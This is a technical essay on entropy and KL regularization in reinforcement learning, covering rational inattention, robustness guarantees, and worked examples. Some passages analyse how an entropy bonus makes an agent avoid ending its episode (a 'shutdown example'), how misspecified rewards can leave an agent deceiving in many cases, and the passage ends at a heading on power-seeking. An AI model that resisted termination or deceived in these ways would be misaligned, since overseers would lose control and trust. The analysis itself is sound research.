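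In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani apply a similar idea to sequences of actions, which they compare to codes in communication. They supplement the expected future reward of reinforcement learning with "information-to-go", the information an agent still has to process to specify its future actions. For example, suppose one route has 10 steps and five two-way junctions, while another has 12 steps and one such junction. If each step counts as 1 and both directions at a junction are equally habitual, choosing correctly adds a penalty of λ log 2 per junction. The longer route then has the lower total once λ exceeds about 0.72, because it requires fewer choices.

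### Rational inattention and quantal response

Economists reached some of the same formulas by other routes. In rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, people can learn anything about the world but pay for the mutual information between what they learn and the truth. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that a person choosing from a list of options then follows a modified logit rule:

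π(a|w) ∝ p(a) exp(r(w,a)/λ)

Economists call the softmax rule logit, and the modification is the factor p(a), the overall frequency with which the person chooses a. The modified rule is the rate–distortion solution again. As with the clinic at high λ, a person may never consider an option that is occasionally the best.

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, applies softmax choice to games. Each player's action probabilities are a softmax of expected payoffs, given that the other players also choose this way. Ortega and Braun describe it as the special case of their theory with uniform base policies.

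In one example game, Ann and Bob each pick heads or tails. Bob wins 1 if the picks differ. Ann wins 4 if both pick heads and 1 if both pick tails. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, Ann picks heads 50% of the time, as she would if both her prizes were 1. Bob picks heads 20% of the time, which keeps her indifferent between heads and tails. In the quantal response equilibrium at λ = 1, Ann picks heads 72% of the time and Bob 39%. Ann picks heads more often than tails because Bob, responding imperfectly, doesn't pick heads rarely enough to offset her larger prize.

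### People solving puzzles against the clock

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested whether people fall back on habits when they have less time to think. They recruited 30 people online and gave them logic puzzles in the form of colored patterns. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, one of them correct. Participants trained on four puzzles for 90 trials of 10 seconds each, then completed 285 test trials that also included a fifth, unfamiliar puzzle. Each test trial lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. Participants did not know the length in advance, but a cue appeared one second before the end.

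For each person, Ortega and Stocker estimated a base distribution over answers, a utility for each answer to each puzzle, and a β for each duration. The average KL divergence between the observed choices and the fitted model was 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a plain softmax with no base distribution. When people had less time, their choices shifted toward the base distribution, which favored the most frequent correct answer and the all-black and all-white patterns.

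This supports the idea that habits matter under time pressure, but the comparison gives the richer model an advantage. Ortega and Stocker estimated the base distribution from the same choices they used to evaluate the model, so some of the better fit may come from its extra flexibility. A test on new trials would have been more convincing.

The estimated β rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the available time. Rejection sampling would produce this pattern if each draw took a fixed time and the target were above the best utility, because the number of draws then grows exponentially with β. But with only three durations, many other curves would fit as well.

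### Does KL divergence measure the cost of thinking?

The main objection to the theory is that KL divergence measures how much behavior changes, which may have little to do with the time, energy or memory needed to change it. If a chess player thinks for an hour and then plays the move that habit suggested, the divergence is zero despite the hour of thought. Conversely, a simple rule such as "leave when the alarm rings" can change behavior completely with almost no computation.

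The amount of work also depends on the search method. Gottwald and Braun contrast two ways to find an entry in a list. With 1,024 entries, checking them one by one takes about 512 comparisons on average, while repeatedly halving a sorted list takes about 10. Both searches start from a uniform distribution and end in certainty, so the KL divergence is 6.9 nats (10 bits) in each case.

The physical argument doesn't close this gap. At room temperature, the minimum work for one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and ordinary computers use far more. A neural network that represents a policy performs the same calculations for each action whether λ is high or low. In such a system the designer chooses λ, and its value doesn't reflect a limit on computing power.

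Ortega and Braun acknowledged in 2012 that they had not connected their information costs to the time and memory requirements that computer scientists study. In 2015, Ortega and colleagues still described the connection as unknown.

Gottwald and Braun offer a partial answer by starting from a weaker assumption. They require only that a cost rise whenever a decision-maker reduces its uncertainty relative to the base policy, by moving probability toward actions whose density ratio is already higher. Many cost functions meet this condition, including all those of the form

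C(π) = Σ_a p(a) f( π(a)/p(a) )

with f strictly convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the KL divergence.

For every cost of this form, the total cost of deciding in two stages is at most the cost of deciding all at once. KL divergence is the only one for which the two are always equal. Gottwald and Braun therefore suggest that it represents the minimum cost of any strategy. The list search fits this well, since repeated halving needs about one comparison per bit, while checking entries one by one needs many more. But they leave open when a cost can be split into a KL part and a nonnegative remainder. A lower bound is also uninformative when it is zero, as in the chess player's case.

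They also show that as λ falls, every cost function that meets their condition assigns a higher cost to the tilted policy. A designer who uses KL divergence may therefore misjudge how much more effort a lower temperature takes, but will still rank the tilted policies correctly by effort. This holds only if the cost depends on the policy in the required way, and the running time of a particular program may not.

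According to *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021), Sims acknowledged that a psychologist may dislike an information cost because it doesn't explain where the cost arises, while an economist may only want to predict choices. For that purpose, the theory has to predict well, and the choice of divergence is an empirical question. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) works out the theory for alternatives to KL and finds that only KL leads to Shannon's mutual information.

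*Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) tests the choice with a family of costs, indexed by a parameter α, that includes mutual information as a special case. Fitting one α to all subjects, while letting the overall weight on the information cost, λ, vary between them, gave an estimate of about 3, well above the value for mutual information. For those subjects, at least, the standard information cost seems to have the wrong shape, and adjusting λ can't correct that.

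## Robustness to wrong rewards and wrong dynamics

The KL term can represent a cost of information or stabilize learning, and it also offers some protection when the reward is wrong. We can see why in Ortega and Lee's game, where an imaginary adversary lowers the rewards of the actions the agent favors. Later work extended the game to sequences of decisions and to changes in how the world responds to actions. The resulting guarantees cover only certain kinds of error.

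### The adversary behind a KL penalty

Suppose the agent commits to a policy π. The adversary sees the policy and cuts the reward of each action a by c(a), where a negative cut is a raise. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive the adversary's budget for a KL penalty with base policy p and temperature λ:

Σ_a p(a) exp(c(a)/λ) ≤ 1

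A reward cut's contribution to the sum grows exponentially with the size of the cut. The sum is already at its limit of 1 with no cuts, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising another.

Brekelmans and colleagues use convex duality for the general proof, but the one-step case needs only the definition of KL divergence. An adversary who spends the whole budget in effect picks a distribution q over actions and sets c(a) = λ log(q(a)/p(a)). The terms of the sum are then the probabilities q(a), which add up to 1. The average cut that the agent suffers is

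Σ_a π(a) c(a) = λ KL(π‖p) − λ KL(π‖q)

The last divergence is never negative, so the adversary does best by choosing q = π. The agent's worst-case average reward is then its expected reward minus λKL(π‖p). This difference is the free energy, so an agent that maximizes free energy also maximizes its worst-case average reward.

In the three-action example at λ = 1, the tilted policy takes action 3 with probability 0.149, compared with 0.01 under the base policy. The adversary cuts that action's reward by log(0.149/0.01), or about 2.7. It also cuts action 2's reward by 0.7 and raises action 1's by 0.3. Every action is then worth about 0.30, which is the optimal free energy. The agent is therefore indifferent among them, as is usual for a player who randomizes at a Nash equilibrium.

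| Policy | Average reward if the rewards are right | Worst-case average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Tilted policy, λ = 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Always action 3 | 3.00 | −1.61 |

An agent that always takes action 3 does best if the rewards are right, but the adversary can use its whole budget on that action and cut the action's reward by log 100, about 4.6.

### How large an error the guarantee covers

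Errors in real rewards don't keep to a budget. Let c(a) now be the amount by which the given reward for action a exceeds its true value. Subtracting λ log E_p[exp(c/λ)] from every c(a) gives a set of cuts that exactly meets the budget, which leads to a guarantee for errors of any size:

average true reward ≥ F(π) − λ log E_p[exp(c/λ)]

The last term is the amount by which the error weakens the guarantee. Here are some examples:

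| Error in the given reward | Guarantee falls by, λ = 1 | Guarantee falls by, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too high for every action | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 too high for an action with base probability 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 6 too high for an action with base probability 1 in 100 | 1.61 | 5.54 |
| 10 too high for an action with base probability 1 in a million | 0.02 | 8.62 |
| 20 too high for an action with base probability 1 in a million | 6.19 | 18.62 |

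An error on a single action barely lowers the guarantee until it approaches λ log(1/p(a)), where p(a) is the action's base probability. Beyond that threshold, each further unit of error lowers the guarantee by nearly one unit. At λ = 1, the threshold is 4.6 for an action with base probability 1 in 100 and 13.8 for one with base probability 1 in a million. At λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.46 and 1.4.

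The earlier example, in which action 3's reward was 6 too high, falls outside the covered range because an adversary within the budget can cut that reward by at most 4.6. The guarantee drops from 0.30 to −1.32, and the agent's actual average is −0.27. The adversary's 2.7-point cut only makes action 3 as good as the alternatives, so a policy that hedges against this cut does not allow for the possibility that action 3 is harmful.

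The guarantee covers small errors spread over all actions, but these are also the least dangerous. If each reward is overestimated by at most 0.1, then any policy's expected reward is also overestimated by at most 0.1, with or without regularization. The KL penalty helps most with moderate errors on actions that an unregularized maximizer would always take. It generally doesn't protect against large errors on rare actions, because designers who want high reward use a low temperature, which also lowers the threshold above which errors overcome the penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed under the base policy, E_p[exp(c/λ)] can be infinite, and then there is no guarantee.

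A higher temperature gives the adversary a larger set of allowed reward changes. In the limit of high temperature, the adversary can make any change that doesn't lower the base policy's average reward, but the agent then just follows the base policy. In the limit of low temperature, the adversary can't lower any reward, so the agent has no guaranteed protection against lower rewards.

### Sequences of decisions

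Brekelmans and colleagues extend the result to sequences of decisions, with a separate budget in each state. The worst cut to an action's reward against the optimal policy is λ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)), which equals the action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). In their grid example, an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square beside the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A strong penalty lets the agent withstand large changes of this kind but gives it a low guaranteed value, while a weak penalty makes it behave almost deterministically, with little protection.

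An entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform base policy produce the same policy but give different robustness guarantees. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) proved that expected reward plus entropy equals the worst-case expected reward over all reward functions of the form r(s,a) − log q(a|s), where q can be any policy. When the set of actions is finite, log q(a|s) is never positive, so an adversary choosing q can never lower the reward below r(s,a).

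In the three-action example, with a uniform base policy and λ = 1, the worst case under the KL penalty makes every action worth 2.07, which lowers the reward of action 3 by 0.93. The worst case under the entropy bonus, oddly, makes every action worth 3.17, more than any of the original rewards. The agent behaves the same way in both cases. The guarantee under the entropy bonus has a stricter condition because the changed rewards must also make up for the bonus.

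This explains why Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, found that raising the temperature made the set of covered reward functions smaller. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the set grows with temperature once the analysis includes the uniform base policy. The changed rewards must make up for a bonus that grows with the temperature, and measuring from a base policy removes that bonus.

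The duality extends beyond entropy and KL divergence. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a version for any objective that is a concave function of how often the agent visits each state-action pair, including some objectives used for imitation and exploration. It also shows that the regularized policy maximizes the ordinary, unregularized return under the worst-case reward. For a KL penalty, this second result is weaker than it seems, because every policy is optimal under that reward. The worst-case reward is V(s) minus the discounted expected value of the next state, which gives every policy the same return.

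*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts from a chosen set of possible rewards and derives the regularizer that protects against the worst of them, so a designer can guard against particular errors. Robust planning is usually slow because it requires solving a worst-case problem at every step, but this regularized problem takes no longer to solve than other regularized problems. For a KL penalty, Brekelmans and colleagues' analysis covers a larger set of rewards than Derman and colleagues' does, because it allows a decrease in one action's reward to offset an increase in another's.

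When the transition probabilities are also uncertain, Derman and colleagues find that the regularizer must depend on the value function as well. Suppose an adversary can move 1% of the probability from the best next state to the worst. The agent loses 0.01γ times the difference between their values, which is negligible if the next states are about equally good and serious if one is disastrous. *Twice regularized MDPs* therefore penalizes both the policy and the values, and a later version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), states the result as an exact equality between the robust and regularized value functions of a policy. An ordinary entropy or KL term doesn't depend on values in this way, so it can't provide this protection by itself.

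### A guarantee for changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine showed in 2021 that an entropy bonus does protect against some changes in dynamics if the agent trains on a different reward. Suppose that all rewards are positive and that episodes last T steps. An agent that should earn high rewards r under changed dynamics must train on the pessimistic reward

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

where H(s′|s,a) is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes very low rewards especially costly. The entropy term favors states where outcomes are already unpredictable, because an adversary should find it harder to exploit the policy there. If the world is equally noisy everywhere, this term is a constant and the designer can ignore it. Otherwise, computing r̄ requires a good model of the dynamics.

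Let J be the expected total of r̄ plus the policy's entropy at each step, under the training dynamics P. The theorem guarantees that

expected total reward under P̃ ≥ T exp(J)

for every alternative P̃ that satisfies a limit on its difference from P. At each state in an episode, the measure of difference is

log Σ_{a,s′} P(s′|s,a)/P̃(s′|s,a)

with integrals in place of sums for continuous problems. It is large when P̃ makes a common transition rare. The total over an episode must be at most ε on average, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

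The result is a lower bound because of how the proof works:

1. Write the expected reward under P̃ as an average over episodes from the training dynamics, weighting each episode by how much likelier P̃ makes its transitions.
2. Take the logarithm and move it inside the average. By Jensen's inequality, this can only lower the result.
3. Replace the logarithm of the episode's average reward with the average of the log rewards, which can lower it again.
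4. Treat the remaining terms, log(P̃/P), as changes to the reward. The duality for rewards then turns the worst case into an entropy bonus.

The second and third steps of the derivation can make the bound much looser. If an episode has two time steps with rewards of 4 and 0.01, the total reward is 4.01, but the third step of the derivation alone reduces this to 0.4. The bound is therefore weak for tasks that give almost no reward until the end.

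When states and actions are discrete, ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step, so the guarantee covers more changes when the entropy bonus is larger. With continuous actions, the policy's entropy can be negative, and this lower bound then doesn't show how much the guarantee covers.

The covered set also differs from those that robust control normally uses, as Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge. In their example with Gaussian noise, the adversary shifts the next state by β while increasing the noise. The measure of difference grows with ½β², so small shifts add little to it. But they note that it would be infinite if the adversary didn't also increase the noise. A steady push that adds no randomness, such as a constant wind, is thus outside the set. They also acknowledge that maximum entropy methods may not be robust in the standard sense.

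### Tests on simulated robots

Eysenbach and Levine tested whether agents with an entropy bonus coped better with changes they had not trained for. Most tests compared soft actor-critic with an agent trained for reward alone:

| Task | Change after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push a puck to a goal | New obstacle on the usual route | Entropy agent often got around it, reward-only agent almost always hit it |
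| Press a button | Button appeared nearer or farther away | Entropy agent succeeded more reliably |
| Push a puck to a goal | Puck displaced after 20 steps | Only the agent with the largest entropy bonus withstood larger displacements |
| Insert a peg in a hole | Hole moved to the worst position a search could find | Both succeeded nearly always for small shifts, only the entropy agent at 1.5 and 2 cm, neither beyond that |

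The entropy agents had learned several ways to do each task, so some of those ways still worked after the change. Adding random noise to an ordinary policy is a poor substitute for learning this variety. In a navigation test with a new L-shaped obstacle, noise helped the ordinary agent get past the obstacle but also pushed it into penalized areas. The entropy agent moved precisely when it was close to those areas and varied its route where there was room.

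A harder comparison used two methods designed for robustness, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which train an agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. The tests changed the masses of three simulated robots, with 30 episodes for each of five random seeds. Soft actor-critic with a large entropy bonus did about as well as the specialized methods or better, and it is much simpler. Those methods were built on DDPG, an older algorithm, so Eysenbach and Levine also tested them with larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. These changes made little difference, except that larger networks made PR-MDP the best method on the Hopper robot at high masses.

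These experiments are good evidence that varied behavior helps with moderate physical changes, but weaker evidence for the theorem. A new obstacle makes some previously common transitions impossible, which makes the measure of difference infinite. The theorem also requires random dynamics, while robot simulators of this kind are normally deterministic. The benefit seems to extend beyond what Eysenbach and Levine proved, so an engineer can't use the proof to predict when it will stop.

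Another test, on four standard control tasks, measured performance under the worst-case reward, r(s,a) − log π(a|s). Only the entropy agent did well, which was almost inevitable because the average of this reward is exactly the expected reward plus entropy that the agent had trained to maximize. The test confirms that training worked, but it doesn't show that the agent can handle the reward errors designers make.

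A more useful experiment used ten problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, and the agent had to do well under the worst of the five. Eysenbach and Levine started with these functions and searched for a single training reward whose covered set included them all, then computed the maximum entropy policy for it. On average, this policy achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for a uniform policy and 56% for optimizing the lowest of the five rewards for each action. The method requires a list of the plausible reward functions, which designers may not have, and it offers no special protection against errors missing from the list.

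Eysenbach and Levine caution that maximum entropy methods are not necessarily the best robust methods, and that robustness appeared only with relatively large entropy bonuses. An engineer who lowers the temperature to get more reward, as many do late in training, gives up some of this protection.

### Searching at random for a hidden goal

The 2019 paper also describes tasks for which random choice is optimal even without an adversary. In one, someone has hidden a cookie in one of two jars, and an agent keeps looking until it finds the cookie. An agent that always looks in the left jar may never find it. In a more realistic example, a doctor who doesn't know which illness a patient has may try treatments until the patient recovers.

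Let p(a) be the probability that option a is the right one, and let the agent choose with fixed probabilities π(a) at every attempt. If a is right, the agent needs 1/π(a) attempts on average, so the expected number of attempts is

Σ_a p(a)/π(a)

Minimizing this subject to Σ_a π(a) = 1 gives π(a) ∝ √p(a). A maximum entropy agent follows exactly this policy if its reward is ½ log p(a) and its temperature is 1. If the left jar holds the cookie with probability 0.9, the results are:

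| How the agent searches | Chance of choosing the left jar | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 100% | Infinite |
| In proportion to p | 90% | 2.0 |
| In proportion to √p | 75% | 1.6 |
| At random | 50% | 2.0 |
| Left first, then right | – | 1.1 |

The last row shows the main weakness of this account. Random choice is best only if the agent can't remember which options have failed. A doctor who can read the patient's record should not prescribe a treatment that has already failed. The account fits better when the agent can't keep a record, or when it can't tell that two attempts belong to the same task.

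Eysenbach and Levine suggest that this result may help to explain probability matching, the tendency of people and many animals to choose options in proportion to how often each is rewarded. But matching would mean choosing the left jar 90% of the time, and the optimal policy chooses it only 75% of the time. They also argue that maximum entropy methods may work well because each one solves some hidden-goal problem, even if its designer doesn't know which. This is a weak explanation, since any policy that gives every option some probability is optimal for some set of goal probabilities p. To use the result, a designer must know the probabilities of the possible goals and set the reward accordingly.

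### Small changes in the reward

A designer may also want assurance that a slight change to the reward won't transform the agent's behavior. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) compares ordinary and entropy-regularized agents. If no reward changes by more than δ, an ordinary agent's optimal Q-values change by at most δ/(1−γ), but its optimal policy can change discontinuously.

Jumps in the optimal policy occur where actions tie for the highest Q-value. In the proof, Xu raises the Q-value of one tied action by a small amount ε, then uses the Bellman equation to find a reward that produces the new values. This reward differs from the original by at most (1+γ)ε, yet the agent now always takes the raised action. The policy jumps even if the agent had randomized evenly among m tied actions, because a share (m−1)/m of the probability moves to the raised action.

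Ties and near-ties are common in language models, since many wordings can answer a question equally well. Xu argues that this helps explain why a small bonus for format or brevity can abruptly change a model's style. A designer can also use the effect deliberately, by adding a small reward to select the preferred answer from several equally correct ones.

An entropy bonus removes the jumps. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than δ, the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

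δ / (2λ(1−γ))

The same bound holds for a KL penalty to a fixed base policy, because the penalty only adds a fixed term to each action's exponent. In a one-step problem with λ = 1, a reward change of 0.1 can move at most 5% of the probability. But the bound can be very loose in long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, it is 50% for a reward change of 0.001 and reaches 100% at 0.002, so it gives no guarantee for changes that large or larger.

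An entropy bonus or KL penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, but it doesn't correct a wrong reward. Suppose an honest answer and a deceptive one receive the same score. An agent that only maximizes reward may choose either, and a slight change in the score can make it switch completely. An agent with an entropy bonus gives both answers the same probability and shifts gradually as the scores change, so it still deceives in a large share of cases. With a KL penalty, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities stays the same as under the base policy, so the agent mostly prefers the honest answer only if the base policy already did.

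## Why an entropy bonus favors states with many options

With k actions, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform base policy differ by the constant λ log k. This constant doesn't affect a single decision, but it can affect a sequence of decisions. An agent with an entropy bonus collects it more times in a longer episode, and the bonus is larger in states with more actions. The agent therefore has a reason to seek states with more actions even when they bring no reward.

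### An agent that can end its own episode

Suppose that every reward is zero. At each step, four actions lead back to the same situation and a fifth ends the episode, after which there is nothing more to collect. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the soft Bellman equation is

V = log( 4e^(0.9V) + 1 )

The solution is V ≈ 13.9. Choosing evenly among the four continuing actions gives an entropy bonus of log 4, or 1.39 nats, at every step, and the discounted sum of these bonuses is 1.39/(1 − 0.9). The agent ends the episode with probability e^(−V), or about one in a million per step, compared with 0.2 under a uniform policy.

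With a KL penalty to the uniform policy, the equation becomes V = log( 0.8e^(0.9V) + 0.2 ), whose solution is V = 0. The agent then follows the uniform policy and keeps its 0.2 chance of ending the episode. The KL penalty leaves out the log 5 that the entropy bonus in effect adds for each step survived.

| Discount γ | Soft value with entropy bonus | Chance of ending, entropy bonus | Chance of ending, KL penalty |
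|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.89 | 0.056 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 13.9 | 1 in a million | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 139 | 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 0.2 |

Changing λ doesn't affect the agent's behavior here, because there are no rewards and λ scales every value equally. When there are rewards, λ determines how strongly the agent prefers states with many options. At γ = 0.9, the reward for ending the episode would have to be about 20λ for the agent to end it half the time.

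Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, built agents whose only reward is entropy. These agents avoid states in which only one action remains forever, and the researchers describe this as an implicit survival instinct. In one test, an agent used up energy as it moved through four rooms and died if it ran out. It wandered widely when it had plenty of energy, but headed for food with almost no randomness when it had little. With a KL penalty to a uniform policy instead of the entropy reward, the same agent would move at random even when close to death.

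### Keeping away from cliffs

This preference can make an agent safer. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) calls an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. If a policy takes only viable actions, its entropy in each state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there. States beside a hazard have fewer viable actions, so their maximum entropy is lower. This lowers the value of states that lead to them, and the effect weakens with distance.

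Their simplest example is a grid in which the agent has to get around a cliff, with a penalty of 1 per step. In one version a fence blocks the cliff, so the agent has three actions instead of four in the squares beside it, and the largest possible bonus there falls from 1.39λ to 1.10λ. As λ rises, the agent's most likely path moves away from the cliff and takes longer. If λ is high enough, an agent that starts on the left heads for the top-left corner and never reaches the target.

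Without the fence, the entropy bonus alone does not protect the agent from the cliff. An agent that falls off stays there, but it keeps collecting the bonus because it still has four actions to choose from, even though none of them does anything. It also no longer incurs the step penalty. With their discount factor of 0.95, the cliff would be worth 27.7λ, exactly as much as the target.

The designer therefore has to add a penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any temperature λ, a large enough penalty brings the policy as close as desired to the one with the fence. No finite penalty makes the chance of falling exactly zero, but a large enough one ensures that the most likely action is always safe. Any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small as λ rises, and the penalty their proof requires grows linearly with λ. If failure ends the episode, the agent also loses its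 future bonuses, and this further penalty grows automatically with λ.

Massiani and colleagues then trained soft actor-critic on two simulated machines, ending each episode at failure. They rewarded a pendulum for leaning toward an angle that its motor was too weak to hold, and a one-legged robot, Hopper, for moving forward. They trained without disturbances, then tested with a random force drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. During tests, the agent took its most likely action. The table gives the percentage of episodes without failure, averaged over 25 training runs.

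| Temperature | Pendulum, ε = 1.0 | Pendulum, ε = 1.8 | Hopper, ε = 0 | Hopper, ε = 0.5 | Hopper, ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0 | 93 | 31 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 92 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 54 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 92 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 85 | 89 | 83 | 48 |

Higher temperatures clearly helped the agents withstand disturbances, although most of the improvement had appeared by λ = 0.8. The agents also earned less reward. The pendulum stood more upright, farther from its target angle, and Hopper moved more slowly. In some high-temperature runs, Hopper learned to stand still and collect the reward for not falling. The table counts those runs as successes, so it measures safety but not task performance. Hopper's results also varied widely between runs.

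These results concern whether the agent avoids failure, whereas the adversarial guarantee in the previous section concerns its reward. Massiani and colleagues have not proved how much disturbance the agent can withstand at a given temperature.

### When the better option requires precision

An agent that prefers states with many options will also avoid a good route that requires exact actions. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show this in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* with an example in which an agent makes two decisions. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The agent then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero earns a reward of 1, and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

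An agent that cares only about reward should go to the good state and pick a number near zero. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the entropy bonus reverses this preference:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | 1 | −1 |
| Width of the range that earns it | 0.2 | 2 |
| Entropy of a uniform choice within that range | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| Soft value of the state | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| Discounted value at the first decision | −0.603 | −0.304 |

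Soft actor-critic learned to pick numbers around the middle of the bad half, while PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to pick from the good half. The exact maximum entropy policy is less extreme than the one soft actor-critic learned and would choose the good state 43% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the Gaussian actor, which can't spread its choices evenly over the narrow range. With the policies soft actor-critic learned for the second decision, the two values were about −1.70 and −0.49.

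The exact soft values favor the good state when the temperature λ is below about 0.87, but Zhang and colleagues point out that rescaling the rewards recreates the problem at any temperature. At λ = 1, the penalty in the bad state is too small, and a reward below about −1.3 there would restore the right preference. A KL penalty to a uniform policy would not help, because both routes involve two choices from the same range, so the constants that the entropy bonus omits cancel.

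Zhang and colleagues generalize the example to any decision problem with continuous actions. They insert an extra state before each possible next state. Some actions in the extra state lead to the original next state, and the rest lead to a dead end. By adjusting the two ranges of actions and the reward at the dead end, they can make the maximum entropy policy at the original state anything they like, without changing the policy that earns the most reward. By doing this at every state, they can make the maximum entropy agent follow the worst policy in the original problem.

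This doesn't contradict the earlier limit on lost reward, which applies when the number of actions is finite. With continuous actions, a sufficiently precise policy can have arbitrarily low entropy, so there is no such limit. The theorem proves that these traps can exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Their experiments suggest that similar problems arise in practice. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a curve, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each rotor, and controlling a four-legged robot. It learned the quadrotor task well when a simplified model left it less to control. At one point in the vehicle task, when the car was about to leave the track, soft actor-critic steered it farther off, while a critic trained on the same data without entropy favored steering back, as PPO did. Once the car is far off course, most actions are about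 equally bad, so the agent can choose at random with little loss of reward and collect the entropy bonus.

PPO differs from soft actor-critic in many other ways, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of entropy. SAC-AdaEnt, a variant of soft actor-critic, allows a more informative test. It trains one pair of critics with the entropy bonus and another without it. When the two pairs give very different estimates for a state, the actor learns from the pair trained without the bonus. The table gives average scores with standard deviations, and higher scores are better.

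| Task | Soft actor-critic, λ = 0.2 | Soft actor-critic, automatic λ | SAC-AdaEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Acrobot | −45 ± 8 | – | −36 ± 16 |
| Obstacle2D | 502.0 ± 0.6 | – | 501.5 ± 0.6 |

The quadrotor result is the strongest evidence that entropy in the critics caused the trouble. The vehicle scores overlap a good deal, so they are weaker evidence. Soft Q-learning also improved with the same change, from −6,082 to −4,499 on the quadrotor and from −2,715 to −2,078 on the vehicle.

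On the last three tasks in the table, soft actor-critic beat PPO. In Obstacle2D, for example, a wall stands between the agent and its goal. PPO kept heading for the attractive area in front of the wall and became less random as it trained, while soft actor-critic found a way around the wall.

### Negative entropy

With a finite list of actions, surviving another step never reduces the total bonus. With continuous actions, another step can reduce it, because a uniform choice from a range of width w has entropy log w, which is negative if w is below 1.

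Suppose a machine can either stop for good or keep moving an arm forever, and all rewards are zero. It may choose any movement between −1 and 1 decimeter. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, uniformly random movement gets an entropy bonus of 0.69 nats per step, a discounted total of 6.9, so continuing is better than stopping. If the designer measures the same movements in meters, the range is −0.1 to 0.1. The bonus is then −1.61 nats per step, a total of −16.1, so stopping is better. Changing the unit reverses the preference, although the machine and its movements are the same. With a KL penalty to a uniform distribution over the range instead of the entropy bonus, random movement has a value of zero in both units.

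This matters for soft actor-critic because its automatic tuning often targets a negative entropy. If the policy meets a target of −0.5 nats per action component, the entropy term lowers the objective on average with each extra step. Ending the episode on failure then makes failure more attractive instead of adding an extra penalty, because the agent avoids the negative entropy terms of later steps.

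### Counting the same action twice

Even with a finite list of actions, the result depends on how the designer counts them. In the shutdown example, suppose the designer splits each of the four continuing actions into two with identical effects. The entropy agent's soft value rises from 13.9 to 20.8, and its chance of ending the episode falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

An agent with a KL penalty isn't affected if the designer splits the base probability in the same way. If an action has base probability p and its two copies get p₁ and p₂, with p₁ + p₂ = p, then

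p₁e^(Q/λ) + p₂e^(Q/λ) = pe^(Q/λ)

so the soft value and the combined probability of the copies stay the same. In the shutdown example, each copy would get 0.1 and the chance of ending the episode would stay at 0.2. But if the designer instead makes the base policy uniform over the new list of nine actions, that chance falls to 0.11. A uniform base policy thus also depends on how the designer lists the actions.

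Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of duplicate actions in a four-room grid. The agent had 100 steps to get from the bottom-right corner to a goal in the top-left, and its list of actions contained many copies of "right". With more copies, soft actor-critic stayed near its starting corner and failed to reach the goal.

Baram and colleagues replace the entropy of actions with the entropy of next states. In a deterministic world, this counts all actions that lead to the same next state as one action. Their agent reached the goal despite the duplicate actions. The method also improved results on simulated robots that received reward only after traveling some distance, but made little difference when rewards were frequent.

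Their remedy weakens but does not remove the preference for continuing. In the shutdown example, the four continuing actions have the same result, so they count as one, and the agent ends the episode about one time in six. If the four actions led to different states with equally good prospects, the chance of ending the episode would again be about one in a million.

### Future options and power

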